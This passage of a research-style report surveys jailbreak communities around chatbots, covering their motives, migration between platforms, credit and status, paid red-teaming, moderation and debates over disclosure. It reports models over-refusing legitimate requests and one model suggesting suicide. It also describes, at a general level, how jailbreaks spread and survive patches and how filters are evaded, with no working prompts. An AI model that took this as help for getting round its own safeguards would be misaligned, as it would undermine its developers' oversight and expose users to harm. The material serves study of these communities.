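Wrong refusals give many people a reason to try a jailbreak. In a survey of 95 people for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66 percent said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. The sample was small, and respondents judged their own requests. They also reported refusals, not jailbreak attempts, and some will have given up or asked elsewhere.

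People who believe a chatbot has misread their request may not think they are jailbreaking when they try to get around the refusal. One person who told Grosse and Ebert that this had happened added, "I was doing nothing wrong". Such people need to reword the request more than they need a community, although a forum can supply a prompt if rewording fails.

Some users want blunt or offensive humour, as in the "evil" versions of ChatGPT that came before DAN, but there is no reliable estimate of how many do. Those who told Grosse and Ebert that they had tried to get past a refusal for entertainment may have wanted a rude joke, enjoyed the challenge or been writing a romance. Counting insults in transcripts would not help much, since an insult can be a joke, a line in a story or plain abuse.

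The number of people who want help with wrongdoing is also unknown. The sale of jailbreaks on Telegram suggests that some people will pay for them, but it doesn't show how many people buy them or what the buyers do afterwards.

### New groups and old ones

Graphika's *Character Flaws* (March 2025) gives the fullest account of how people who want refused content organise themselves. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, was investigating harmful character chatbots and the people who build them. It took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement between August 2024 and January 2025 from each of eight subreddits about character chatbots. A program grouped posts with similar meanings, and Graphika sorted the groups into five themes, including recommending platforms with fewer restrictions and sharing ways past filters. Graphika also studied 4chan archives and public Discord servers.

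Some communities formed to evade guardrails. Their members wanted erotic role-play, which chatbots restricted, and they met on 4chan, Discord and specialist subreddits. Other communities existed before chatbots, such as online networks that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, and a fandom devoted to notorious killers. Their members adopted chatbots as another way to pursue an existing interest.

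If a good model stopped refusing requests, a community that exists to get round filters would probably lose part of its purpose. Blocking an older network's jailbreaks would probably not be enough to break it up, because its members would still share their original interest.

Some people who build harmful characters belong to neither kind. Graphika thought that individuals made most of the hateful or extremist characters that had no erotic purpose. It found at most 50 hateful or extremist characters on each of the five platforms it searched, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its keyword search will have missed some, and the count does not show how many people used them.

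Graphika's design is better suited to describing communities than to estimating their size. Posts with high engagement over-represent whatever gets a reaction, and the analysts were looking for harm, so they had less reason to describe people writing ordinary romances. They did find disagreement within the groups, including over sexual content involving minors.

In every community studied, a few highly skilled members did the technical work for people who knew much less. These experts altered open-weight models or wrote jailbreaks for commercial ones, then built the result into a character or a file of ready-made settings. A beginner could load the file and start chatting without understanding the jailbreak, or perhaps even noticing it. Some experts also made characters on request. Because some 4chan boards delete inactive threads, members saved guides on other sites, where newcomers could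 still find them.

### Moving when filters tighten

Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to, shows what happens when people lose content they are used to. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined 1,468 of its most popular characters and 2,078 posts from related subreddits. The descriptions of 63 percent of the characters set up an intimate relationship with the user, although "intimate" ranged from a marriage to a secret crush.

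The platform had recently added filters against sexual scenes. Reddit users complained that it now blocked even kissing and cuddling, and that replies sometimes stopped halfway through. Some asked how to get around the filters, and users who managed to do so posted the results and received praise. Many also believed that the filters had made the characters duller, though a change to the underlying model could have had the same effect.

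A smaller group had the opposite complaint, that characters turned sexual without being asked. One user was upset when a character described coercive sex. Some people therefore wanted the protection of filters that others on the same platform were trying to escape.

Kieserman and colleagues infer from users' frustration that heavily restricted users "may turn to" less regulated platforms. They labeled posts about moving elsewhere, including posts about tools that members had built to help, but published no count. A count would have been hard to interpret, because 830 of the 2,078 posts came from a search for discussions of addiction.

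*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) provides more direct evidence that users move between platforms. It analysed 3,292 posts from 24 subreddits, written between 2017 and 2025, in which people described romantic or sexual relationships with chatbots. About a quarter of the posts (847) concerned platforms' rules and moderation. Users who thought the rules had tightened often asked for or recommended alternatives, mostly on the grounds that another platform allowed more erotic content. Several had left one platform but continued with AI companions elsewhere.

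Strictness was only part of the reason users left. They also could not tell what the rules allowed, and one complained that scenes the platform had permitted a month earlier now disappeared. Some had paid for a subscription hoping to restore the old behaviour, without success. Others could not reach anyone at the company for an explanation. Clearer but equally strict rules might therefore have kept some of these users.

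Some people stop altogether. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a teenager who left Character.AI when "even hugs started getting blocked". Others in the study drifted away because they had made friends, gone back to school or found a job, so tighter filters do not explain every departure.

Usage data are also consistent with a move towards open-weight models. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, closed models handled about 70 percent of role-play text on OpenRouter in May 2025 but only 42 percent by late that year. They think looser filters are part of what attracts users. However, the figures do not track individual users between models, and lower prices or new users could explain some of the change.

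### Do they leave once they have what they want?

The sources show that beginners ask for working solutions, and someone who needs a single answer has little reason to return. People who want content may leave once they have a prompt that works, while the curious stay to compare notes. But nobody appears to have followed the people who want content to see whether they left.

Posting counts are not much help as evidence. In Chang and colleagues' collection, 91 percent of authors appeared only once, but they had filtered nearly 1.4 million posts down to 3,292. Someone who appeared once could have written hundreds of other posts on the same forums.

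Role-players have good reasons to stay in jailbreak communities, because they need the model to comply every time they use it and a new filter can ruin a story that has been running for months. Graphika found lasting communities with their own customs and debates, whose members regularly updated a ranking of models by how well they role-play. These members most readily abandon a model or a platform, and they may rely on the community to find the next one.

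People who enjoy the puzzle and people who want a story differ more clearly in what they do once a jailbreak works. Those who enjoy the puzzle may stop there, and even a failed attempt can entertain them. Those who want a story then start generating it, and they consider even an ingenious attempt a waste of time if it doesn't produce one.

Graphika notes that an open-weight model can sometimes make a jailbreak unnecessary, and beginners can download a version that someone else has already modified. This suits people who want the content, but not those who want the challenge of overcoming a refusal.

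Uncensored open models have only partly replaced jailbreaks. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about complicated installation, expensive hardware and models that performed worse than commercial ones, especially in languages other than English. One asked why running a model privately should be harder than running Firefox. Lee and colleagues collected these posts only up to January 2025. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and services such as OpenRouter let people use them without buying hardware. Still, the communities that Graphika studied were exchanging jailbreaks for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when uncensored open models were already available, so at least some members thought the commercial models were worth the effort of jailbreaking.

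### Why hobbyists and offenders are hard to tell apart

The same request can serve an innocent or a harmful purpose. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* gives the example of someone who asks about common gaslighting tactics to check whether another person is manipulating them. A manipulator could type the same request and give the same explanation. A jailbreak on a public forum reveals even less, because it may not mention what the reader will use it for. An outsider who sees that it has a thousand views can't tell how many came from novelists and how many from fraudsters.

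Software built by hobbyists spreads in a similar way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces a model that a company commissioned from a developer who had started as a hobbyist. Volunteers and others in the community republished it in 73 versions for different kinds of software. On GitHub, 77 projects used either this model or the company's wider service, including chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of a chatbot with a criminal brand. The people who republished the model may not have known about the clone or approved of it.

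A project with a criminal name may be a joke or a swindle aimed at would-be criminals, and a fraudster can use an ordinary-looking chatbot, so one in 77 should not be read as the share of projects that are criminal. People can also belong to more than one group. Someone can join a forum for its stories and later use what they learned there to cheat others.

The law offers no easy test either. A jailbreak often breaks the terms a user accepted when opening an account, but that is usually not a crime in itself. Under the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on the main federal hacking law, a breach of a website's terms is not enough for prosecutors to bring a charge. The policy also protects good-faith security research, and Kieserman and colleagues cited that protection to support collecting data from Character.AI.

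Criminal liability usually depends on what someone does with the model or its output, such as defrauding a victim, although some material is illegal to make or possess however a person obtained it. Graphika found people reselling access keys to commercial models, which breaks the companies' terms. If a seller stole the keys, that could also be a crime, but a buyer who only wanted a better story might never ask where they came from. A company can close that buyer's account without deciding whether anyone committed a crime, so the number of banned accounts would be a poor estimate of how many criminals a community contains.

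## How do members earn credit and status?

Members earn credit by posting a jailbreak, or a striking reply from a model, under a name that other members recognise. The communities have no shared record of who wrote what, so credit depends on handles, on people acknowledging their sources, and on others remembering who posted first. A few well-known jailbreakers have used their reputation to get paid work.

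The early enthusiasts were careful to credit authors. One interviewee, who had published a collection of examples, worried that Inie and colleagues had the wrong idea about it. "I didn't come up with all of that stuff," the interviewee said, explaining that most of the examples came from other people and that readers could see each author's icon or initials.

They also borrowed each other's ideas constantly. The interviewee who compared the Twitter circle to improv said people would "mess around with the same idea over and over". Anyone could take up an idea without asking, as long as they did not pass it off as their own. This rule was easy to keep among about a dozen active people, who would probably have noticed a stolen prompt. The interviews are weaker evidence about large forums, where most readers don't know the authors. Anyone who took credit for other people's work would also have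 been unlikely to tell a researcher.

### Attention as a reward

Between 7 and 13 of the 28 interviewees mentioned earning social credit, either by adding something valuable to the discussion or by getting a reaction on social media. They mentioned it after the researchers asked directly about rewards other than interest and enjoyment, so the answers show that many jailbreakers noticed the attention, but not that they would have stopped without it.

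The posts that earned the most attention were not always the hardest to produce. One interviewee recalled a tweet, seen by about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT rewrote the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. ChatGPT's guardrails were unlikely to block this request. A joke like this can appeal to more people than a clever way past a filter, which only other jailbreakers are likely to appreciate.

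Some people also worked harder because they expected an audience. Amateurs would occasionally spend up to a day on an attack if they planned to write an article or blog post about it. Publishing carried little risk of disapproval, since only one interviewee had ever received a complaint.

Attention brought Pliny the Liberator collaborators. Pliny told VentureBeat in May 2024 that the Discord server BASI began with "a handful of Twitter friends" who had seen Pliny's early posts. They challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of customised versions of ChatGPT, and invented red-teaming games for each other. Success in those games would have earned respect from people who could judge the games' difficulty, which most of a large audience on X cannot do.

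Credit and anonymity can conflict. Inie and colleagues usually identified their interviewees by number, but withheld the number of one whose tweet had gone viral, because readers could have found the tweet and linked its author to every other quote under that number. They also withheld the number of an interviewee who answered a question with an artwork called *Promptmancer*, but credited the artwork to its creator, feddie xtzeth.

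Members can earn credit without revealing their identity by keeping the same pseudonym. Pliny has built a reputation on X as elder_plinius without giving a legal name, and kept the handle while changing titles from "the Prompter" to "the Liberator".

### How a jailbreak carries its author's name

A post on Reddit or Discord shows the handle of the person who posted the prompt, but that person may have copied it from somewhere else. Some of the accounts that Shen and colleagues counted as posting a single jailbreak may have belonged to people sharing someone else's work.

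Some authors put their alias in the jailbreak's title. Graphika found that people who build character chatbots often named jailbreaks this way. This is especially useful on 4chan, where people normally post without a name. The alias can keep the author credited when someone saves the jailbreak on another site or loads it as a file of ready-made settings.

Pliny's prompt for GPT-4o made the model print a decorative line spelling "LOVE PLINY" in its reply, so anyone who posted a screenshot would also advertise Pliny. Someone copying the prompt could try to delete the line, but few users know which parts of a prompt matter, so leaving it in was safer.

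Version numbers give authors less credit. Users could tell from the name "DAN 5.0" that the prompt was newer than DAN 3.0, but not that a different person had written it. Nobody controlled the name, so anyone could post the next version, and work by several people looked like one product.

Public repositories and annotated collections keep better records because a curator can name the author, link to the original post and explain what the prompt did. Several of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had started such collections because the material was scattered. However, a collection can also shift credit from authors to the curator, since readers may remember where they found a prompt and forget who wrote it. This is presumably why the interviewee with the blog post was so anxious to correct the record.

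Members still shared most knowledge as screenshots when the interviews took place. A screenshot may crop out the author's name, and a search engine may not find the words in it. Copied text loses its author's name even more easily, because whoever pastes a prompt into a new post has to add the credit deliberately. Many authors could not have proved that a prompt was theirs anyway. One kept prompts in "a jumbled mess" of notes and documents, and another split them between a phone's notes app and GitHub discussion threads.

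Rewording makes authorship harder to define, even when every change is recorded. If one person invents a character, a second makes the prompt work again after an update, and a third shortens it, all three have contributed to the version people use. Walker usually gets credit for DAN, but others had rewritten it several times by the time it became famous.

### The dilemma of publication

Members earn full credit for a jailbreak only when other people can see that it works. But publishing a jailbreak to gain a reputation also lets the developer see it, and the developer may then patch it.

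Pliny has usually published jailbreaks immediately. Pliny posted the GPT-4o prompt on X the day the model came out, when interest was high and few rivals had had time to post their own. Speed matters because two people can find similar weaknesses independently, and the one who waits may look like an imitator.

Pliny also has less to lose by publishing a jailbreak than most people do, especially a beginner who found one working prompt by luck. Pliny told VentureBeat that, to their knowledge, none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. They said that when someone reported a failed prompt, a few more attempts or a couple of changed words would get it working again. The article, however, describes the GPT-4o prompt as working until OpenAI patched it. These accounts could both be true if the patch stopped the original wording but not a close variation, and Shen and colleagues also found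 that small changes could revive older jailbreaks. Still, Pliny is the only source for this record and has an interest in appearing unbeatable.

Other authors share a jailbreak only within a closed group. The clearest evidence is the "Anarchy" family of prompts, which Discord users asked one another to keep off public platforms. These authors gave up a large audience but could still impress the people whose opinion they probably valued most. Shen and colleagues could observe these groups only because their servers were listed in a public directory, so the groups were not very closed. There is almost no evidence about how credit works in groups that outsiders cannot enter, such as the collective BT6 or private group chats.

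A jailbreak's author can also post a screenshot of the output, which convinces most viewers that the model produced it without giving the developer the exact prompt. Graphika found a similar custom among character-chatbot users, who saved transcripts and sometimes displayed them as trophies. Other transcripts served as demonstrations or erotic stories, and at least one website automatically collected images of transcripts from 4chan. Some users may have left out the prompt simply because they found the conversation more interesting.

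Posting only the model's output is weaker proof of a jailbreak than sharing the prompt. People can edit a screenshot, leave out failed attempts, or describe an ordinary role-play as a breakthrough. Without the prompt, other members can't test the claim and have to rely on the poster's reputation, which favours people who are already well known. Studies that collect prompts leave out posts that contain only a result, so it is unclear how often members withhold their methods.

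Some people try to sell jailbreaks instead of sharing them for public credit. ZeroFox found such offers on Telegram, but they don't show how much sellers earn. When VentureBeat asked Pliny in 2024 whether governments or private contractors had tried to buy jailbreaks, Pliny replied, "I don't believe so!" This is weak evidence about the market today, because it is an old answer from one person who gave prompts away. Sellers also need a reputation, because buyers can't inspect a prompt before paying without getting it for free.

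### Contests and commissions

A contest can partly resolve the dilemma of how to prove that an attack works without publishing it, because the organiser can confirm the result privately. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, contestants almost always had to make a model produce the same harmless phrase, under constraints that changed over ten levels. Success depended on whether the phrase appeared, so nobody needed to argue about whether an answer was dangerous or accurate.

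A contest with a fixed target may reward a narrow skill. Inie and colleagues suggest that the set goal could have influenced the contestants' strategies. Someone good at getting a model to produce a required phrase may be less good at finding weaknesses nobody thought to look for.

When the target is less exact, a place on the leaderboard is convincing only if contestants trust the judge, especially when they cannot see the attacks or the decisions. In the interview with Latent Space, Pliny questioned whether Anthropic's 2025 contest was judged accurately. Because Anthropic refused to publish the attacks, other jailbreakers also could not learn from the winners.

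Character-chatbot communities also hold competitions. Graphika reports that users of certain 4chan threads have held them weekly since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each competition has a theme, and entrants submit character cards, which are files that describe a chatbot's personality and background. Graphika mentions no prizes, so the reward was probably attention and the pleasure of taking part. The contests are more about characters than jailbreaks, although a card may have a jailbreak built into it.

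Some skilled creators in these groups also take commissions. One used an online form to collect requests for new characters. Others ask the community for ideas, hold a poll and build the one that gets the most votes. Graphika does not mention payment for commissions, and some creators may do the work for recognition or for feedback on their writing.

Members can gain popularity through harmful work as readily as through good writing. Some competition themes in 2024 led entrants to create sexualised characters who were minors, and polls sometimes prompted requests for sexualised young children. A creator who wanted approval from these groups therefore had a reason to make such characters.

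### From hobby to income

Some early jailbreakers hoped to make a living from jailbreaking. One told Inie and colleagues, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." A language researcher had a more defensive motive, believing that anyone who wanted to keep working in the field had to understand the new models quickly. The interviewees' job titles included "staff prompt engineer", so at least one employer was paying for skill with prompts within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

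According to Inie and colleagues, developers urgently needed red teamers and professional prompt engineers, and were already using the most active jailbreakers' public collections. A collection of jailbreaks could therefore serve as a job portfolio. Alex Albert, who built Jailbreak Chat, later went to work for Anthropic.

Pliny rose quickly. In the May 2024 VentureBeat interview, Pliny claimed to have started about nine months earlier, with no previous experience of jailbreaking. This conflicts with the article's statement that Pliny founded BASI in May 2023, so one of the dates is probably wrong. By either account, TIME magazine put Pliny on its 2025 list of influential people in AI, which also included Pope Leo XIV, little more than two years after Pliny started. According to the short entry, Pliny had more than 100,000 followers on X and worked on jailbreaks with other members on Discord.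 The entry is good evidence of Pliny's fame, but not of how Pliny's skill compares with that of people who publish less.

There is less evidence about Pliny's income. Pliny told VentureBeat that it came from contract work, "including some red teaming", but didn't name the clients or say how much of the work involved AI. Pliny also said that AI companies had been in touch and had been "quite impressed". OpenAI has reportedly been one of the clients, and the investor Marc Andreessen has reportedly given Pliny an unrestricted grant. A company that pays for red teaming usually wants to keep the findings confidential, at least until it has fixed the problem, whereas an unrestricted grant leaves the recipient free to publish.

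Other jailbreakers have earned money in less visible ways. Valen Tagliabue is paid to test models, and David McCarthy, the former leader of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, teaches classes for security professionals. Teaching is probably the easiest of these to combine with a public reputation, because students pay for explanation and practice as well as the prompts, many of which they could find for free.

These are the successes that journalists and employers noticed. Nobody appears to have measured how many people tried and failed to make a career of jailbreaking, or how much a typical paid jailbreaker earns.

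### Has money changed the norm of free sharing?

Paid work does not seem to have ended free sharing. Pliny was already doing paid red teaming in May 2024 and still posted the GPT-4o jailbreak for anyone to copy. The two activities can support each other, since free prompts show potential clients what their author can do. The author's ability to write new prompts remains valuable, even though a prompt may be nearly worthless once everyone has it.

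The trade that Graphika documented in the character-chatbot groups was mainly in access to models. It found eight services on 4chan that helped people use commercial models, and a page that sold access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for cryptocurrency. Graphika describes jailbreaks, guides and character cards as things that members shared, though it does not say that all of them were free. It makes sense that people would charge for access but share text files, since running a commercial model costs money each time and copying a file costs almost nothing.

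Some members defend openness even when that means giving up a chance of payment, as Pliny did by staying out of Anthropic's contest. But someone with other income can turn down a prize more easily than a student can.

Money may have had more effect on what skilled members keep private. By 2026, someone with a new jailbreak could enter it in a prize contest, such as Gray Swan's, or use it in confidential work for a client. Either could delay or prevent publication. Measuring this effect would require a record of discoveries that never reached a public forum, which the companies that pay for them are most likely to have.

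## What do the communities forbid, and do they enforce it?

The clearest limits on jailbreak communities come from the platforms that host them, especially the ban on sexual content involving children. Moderators can add their own rules, and members follow unwritten customs, such as crediting a prompt's author. There is little evidence that any of these rules or customs has led a community to remove a jailbreak for being too dangerous.

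### Platforms, moderators and custom

Reddit's content policy distinguishes three sources of rules. Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce sitewide rules, and volunteer moderators enforce each subreddit's additional rules. Members influence other behavior through votes and comments, from which newcomers soon learn what others will tolerate.

Reddit's site-wide rules deal largely with conduct, such as harassment, threats, vote manipulation and returning after a ban. Reddit also asks users to follow the spirit of the rules as well as the letter, which gives admins some freedom to act against things no rule names. The notice that replaced r/ChatGPTJailbreak cites Rule 8, which usually covers "interfering with the normal use of Reddit", according to PiunikaWeb (2025). From that wording, a moderator could hardly have known beforehand whether the rule applied to prompts for another company's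 chatbot.

X is more explicit. Pliny the Liberator noticed that X's terms of service from 15 January 2026 would forbid jailbreaking, along with "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. The terms don't clearly cover a post that only describes how to jailbreak someone else's model, so whether X forbids such posts depends largely on how it interprets them.

Discord can punish a whole community for what some of its members do. Under its *Community Guidelines*, penalties range from a warning to the permanent removal of an account or server, and the company may also report people to law enforcement. In its guidance for servers with a wider reach, Discord expects moderators to handle members' reports and know when to pass them to its safety team, whose staff may temporarily join a server to investigate.

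This gives server owners a strong reason to police whatever Discord treats most seriously. BASI, for example, could lose its server and years of messages over what a few members post. Moderators of large servers therefore probably enforce Discord's rules more strictly than their own.

### What do moderators take down?

Visitors to r/ChatGPTJailbreak now see only a ban notice, and Discord servers usually show their rules only to members. Public sources therefore don't show whether moderators forbade, for example, selling jailbreaks or posting low-effort requests.

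The rules of forums on related subjects are easier to check. In July 2025, one small ChatGPT forum outside Reddit banned pornography and toxic behaviour but allowed jailbreaks for the time being. Its members discussed ChatGPT in general, so this shows only that some moderators thought they might have to ban jailbreaks later.

Even a complete list of a community's rules would be an imperfect guide to what it values. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) measured how common rules about AI were in more than 300,000 public subreddits, but such a count cannot show why a forum lacks a rule. A forum with no rule against malware may tolerate it, or nobody there may ever have posted any.

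The most direct evidence about enforcement comes from David McCarthy, the former leader of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, who has reported never seeing a prompt threatening enough to remove but admitted that misuse is possible. This account covers only dangerous prompts, not how many posts McCarthy removed as spam or for other reasons.

Perhaps nobody posted anything very dangerous, or perhaps McCarthy tolerates more than other people would. It is also hard to tell from a prompt how dangerous it is. A persona prompt like DAN need not contain a forbidden question, because the user can ask one later in a conversation that moderators don't see. The same prompt may be used to get a rude poem or help with fraud.

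A general jailbreak can therefore look milder than a prompt that asks for a drug recipe, even though it can help many more kinds of wrongdoers. To find out how dangerous it is, a moderator would have to try it with dangerous questions and judge whether the answers are correct. Few volunteer moderators have the expertise for this, and the test would usually break the developer's terms.

Custom doesn't restrain members very well either. The early enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were still working out how to behave. One wanted to "set some precedents" because there were few established practices. The only penalty for breaking a custom was other people's disapproval, and complaints were rare.

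One person's restraint also does not stop others from causing harm. The interviewee whose explanation led to violent pictures on a children's story website stressed that they had not attacked the site themselves.

Votes sometimes worked against members' wishes. On Reddit, upvoting a good jailbreak shows it to more people. In early 2023, Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* described users as increasingly paranoid that OpenAI was watching the subreddit and patching jailbreaks as they rose to the top. Anyone who wanted to protect a prompt had to keep it off the forum, as Discord users sharing the "Anarchy" prompts asked one another to do.

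### Sexual content involving minors

Written rules are strictest on sexual content involving children. Discord's *Teen and Child Safety Policy Explainer* (2024) forbids any text or media, "real or generated", that portrays children sexually, so the ban includes stories written by a chatbot. Discord permanently bans people who post this material, and it reports illegal images and grooming to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It can also ban members for what they do on other sites.

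Some platforms for character chatbots have similar rules. JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas* limits the service to adults, with a permanent ban for anyone the company reasonably suspects of being under 18. It also prohibits underage characters "under all circumstances".

The people who use these platforms are less united. Graphika found that they treated the age of users and the age of characters as separate matters. On Reddit, members of the adult chatbot community agreed that people under 18 should stay off platforms with explicit content. They agreed less about what adults should be allowed to write, and some thought sexualised characters who appear to be minors went too far. Contributors to 4chan's technology board, where people have long discussed making such characters, showed little concern.

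Reddit users may have had reasons besides concern for children to want minors kept off adult platforms. Graphika describes a consensus among them that minors are "a liability" for such platforms. The discussion seemed to follow reports that a teenage user of Character.AI had taken his own life and that the company had then tightened its moderation. Adults who had lost content they enjoyed could blame teenagers, so people who wanted looser filters could support the same age limit as people who wanted to protect children.

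Moderation probably explains much of why Reddit's users seem more responsible than 4chan's, but it could do so without changing anyone's mind. If moderators remove posts that defend sexualised child characters, the remaining posts will look more restrained. People who want those characters will also tend to move somewhere that tolerates them, while people who find them repellent will avoid such places.

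Reputation may also matter, because a Reddit user normally keeps one name and can lose the account, whereas most people on 4chan post without a name. Some Reddit users may privately share the views that 4chan users express openly. Graphika also selected the Reddit posts with the most engagement, so it was more likely to miss opinions that the forum had voted down. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after a change in the rules.

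Even if moderation only sorts people into different communities, it makes newcomers to a moderated forum less likely to come across this material by accident. But the people who leave end up among others who share their interest, as in some of the 4chan contests, with fewer members around to object.

The platforms' own enforcement had large gaps. When Graphika searched five of them in January 2025, it identified more than 10,000 chatbots described as sexualised minors or as taking part in sexual role-play involving minors. Nearly all were on one site for sharing character files. The other four, which included JanitorAI, had more than 100 examples. JanitorAI may have tightened its rules or its enforcement since then. Graphika's analysts relied on labels and descriptions and did not test what the characters would write.

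Some creators disguised a character's age or used alternative spellings, which suggests they expected moderators to look for such characters. On the site with thousands of examples, creators labelled the characters openly, so they presumably had little fear of removal. A rule against these characters seems to work only where someone searches for them.

### The jailbreak that Pliny kept back

Pliny normally publishes a jailbreak as soon as it works, but in July 2026 decided to withhold one that was said to work on all the leading models. Pliny cited disclosure to the companies and the fear that publication would lead to "more model bans".

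The word "more" presumably refers to the US government order, apparently prompted by a jailbreak, that had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the month before. Until then, the usual downside of publishing a jailbreak prompt was that the developer patched it, which mattered mainly to the people who used it. After the order, a jailbreak might cause everyone to lose access to a model, including people who had never tried to jailbreak it.

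Pliny's decision is therefore compatible with wanting information to be free. Someone who wants adults to have the widest possible access to AI could keep a jailbreak secret for that reason alone, even if they didn't think it was dangerous.

Responsible disclosure has a different purpose, which is to keep other people from exploiting a weakness before it is fixed. Whoever finds the weakness tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix. This reason for silence would end once the companies had fixed the problem. The fear of bans could last longer, because officials might treat even an old jailbreak as proof that a company's guardrails were weak.

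Keeping a jailbreak off X may not prevent another order. Officials seem to have learned of the jailbreak behind the June order from a report on tests of Fable 5, not from a public post. Pliny's argument depends on how officials respond when they learn of a jailbreak, and a jailbreaker has little control over that.

Companies may have more influence. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again worldwide and published a list of the cyber harms its filters are and are not designed to prevent. The list should help people who find jailbreaks tell a real bypass from an answer the company never meant to block. Anthropic and outside partners have also drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If governments accepted such a scale, finders might know better which discoveries call for a patch and which could lead to a ban.

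Other jailbreakers cannot test Pliny's claim while the prompt is private. Pliny's record makes it plausible that the jailbreak worked on several models, but the claim that it worked on "all the leading models" is much stronger. Pliny could also win admiration for the announcement without the public testing that earlier prompts went through. This was a single decision made soon after an unusual government order, so it does not show that Pliny has adopted delay as a general rule.

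Valen Tagliabue, by contrast, routinely reports jailbreaks privately to developers. Tagliabue is paid to test models, so private reporting fits the work and does little harm to Tagliabue's reputation. Pliny became known through public posts, which makes the July decision to keep one jailbreak back more surprising, although someone so well known also loses little by doing so.

### The arguments over publication

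Private reports to a developer don't reach everyone who needs a warning. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees was worried about companies that build products on top of language models. "We have to tell them that this attack exists," the interviewee said, because there were some applications that nobody should build until it was fixed. The attack was prompt injection, but the argument also applies to jailbreaks. A bank about to give its customers a chatbot should know how easily the chatbot's guardrails fail, but it wouldn't see a confidential report to OpenAI.

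Publishing jailbreaks may also put pressure on developers. *Moral Combat* (2026), an academic paper that explains how a new jailbreak works, acknowledges that malicious users could exploit it but argues that transparency motivates developers to build better guardrails. That argument is plausible, since a company has more to lose when its customers can see the failure. But the paper does not measure whether public jailbreaks get fixed sooner than private ones.

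Developers have encouraged some of this. Fortune (2023) reported OpenAI's position that people should push the limits of its models and that the company learned from the results. Jailbreakers could reasonably take that as an invitation. But models could do much less harm then, so OpenAI's position in 2023 is not a good guide to what someone should publish about a 2026 model.

People who favour delaying publication worry mainly that others will copy the prompts. Anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot at once, without understanding it, while the developer may need days or weeks to respond. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a method for generating attacks but shares its database of successful prompts only with the affected companies. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not release the raw conversations from its attacks. The assumption in both cases is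 that defenders can learn from a general description, while the exact wording mostly helps attackers.

*ADVERSA* (2026) leaves out the prompts that succeeded, though other researchers can ask for them. No developer received advance notice, on the grounds that the prompts used well-known kinds of framing and revealed no new weakness. That is a good reason not to treat the research as an emergency, but a developer might still have found the successful prompts useful, since a developer can know that a type of attack exists without knowing which examples still work.

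A jailbreak's age and circulation also matter. *Blind Compliance* (2026) prints a jailbreak that was already circulating widely and names its creator, who publicly takes credit for it. The researchers decided that printing it would help people who study security more than it would spread the jailbreak, because members of jailbreaking communities could already get it freely. They also could not make their argument without quoting it. These reasons would not justify printing a jailbreak that only one person knew.

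The disagreement depends largely on whether other people already have the jailbreak and whether the developer can fix it. Delay makes most sense for a new jailbreak that works on many models and has a practical fix. If Pliny described the July jailbreak accurately, it met the first of these conditions and possibly the second.

The second condition is often harder to meet. Responsible disclosure comes from computer security, where a programmer can usually correct a particular mistake and send out an update. A patch against a jailbreak may block one wording but not similar ones, as Shen and colleagues found when they reworded old prompts. A finder who promised to wait for a complete fix might never publish. Security researchers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the company has finished.

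Private disclosure also requires the company to respond. The idea was familiar early on, since Inie and colleagues included "responsible disclosure" among the labels they applied to their interviews. But AI Frontiers has argued that people who find flaws independently struggle to reach the companies on acceptable terms, and even academics such as Shen and colleagues had trouble getting an answer.

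This affects unknown members far more than famous ones. A company is likely to notice a message from Pliny, and Tagliabue already works with developers. A beginner who finds one good jailbreak may get no reply, or may have to sign away the right to discuss it. Posting it publicly at least earns some credit and might get the company's attention. Better reporting channels would remove a fair excuse for not reporting a jailbreak first, though they would not persuade people who publish for fun or on principle.

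### Members who see disturbing output

People who test chatbots sometimes get replies that upset them. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed was testing a model designed as a counsellor. When the tester described fairly ordinary problems, the model's reply suggested suicide.

Inie and colleagues distinguish people who were looking for a harmful reply from people who were not. They think someone who spends twenty messages goading a model into saying something toxic will probably not be very shocked when it does. Tagliabue's distress after deliberately manipulating a model suggests that this isn't always true, though it sounds reasonable for insults. People who expect a harmful reply may still feel guilty about how they got it.

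The best-recorded custom for helping others is correcting the belief that a chatbot is conscious. Graphika found that a handful of Reddit users were troubled by characters that seemed sentient, and that other members generally corrected the misunderstanding. This may well have reassured people who feared that a character was suffering. It would do less for someone upset by a violent or abusive scene, who may already know that a program wrote it.

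Researchers have more formal arrangements. When Feng and colleagues asked people to check the labels on hostile conversations with chatbots, they described the material in advance, let the annotators skip any item and limited the length of each session. *ContextualJailbreak* includes the research team among the people its work could harm, because handling sensitive output may be a psychological burden.

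Hobbyists have no employer to make such arrangements. They can stop whenever they like, but some find it hard once they are absorbed. Even a member who only reads a channel may come across somebody else's disturbing screenshot. Friends on a server probably support one another in private messages, where researchers are unlikely to see it. Some of the formal measures would be easy to copy. Discord, for example, lets people hide an image until a reader chooses to open it. A time limit would be much harder to apply to a hobby that people pursue alone and at night.

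## What happens when platforms and AI companies act against them?

Reddit closed the largest specialist jailbreak community, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, in December 2025. Some members moved to Discord, and someone set up a replacement forum within days. Studies of other banned communities suggest that many members drop out after a ban. Losing them may not reduce jailbreaking much, because a few people can write a prompt that thousands use.

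### The ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

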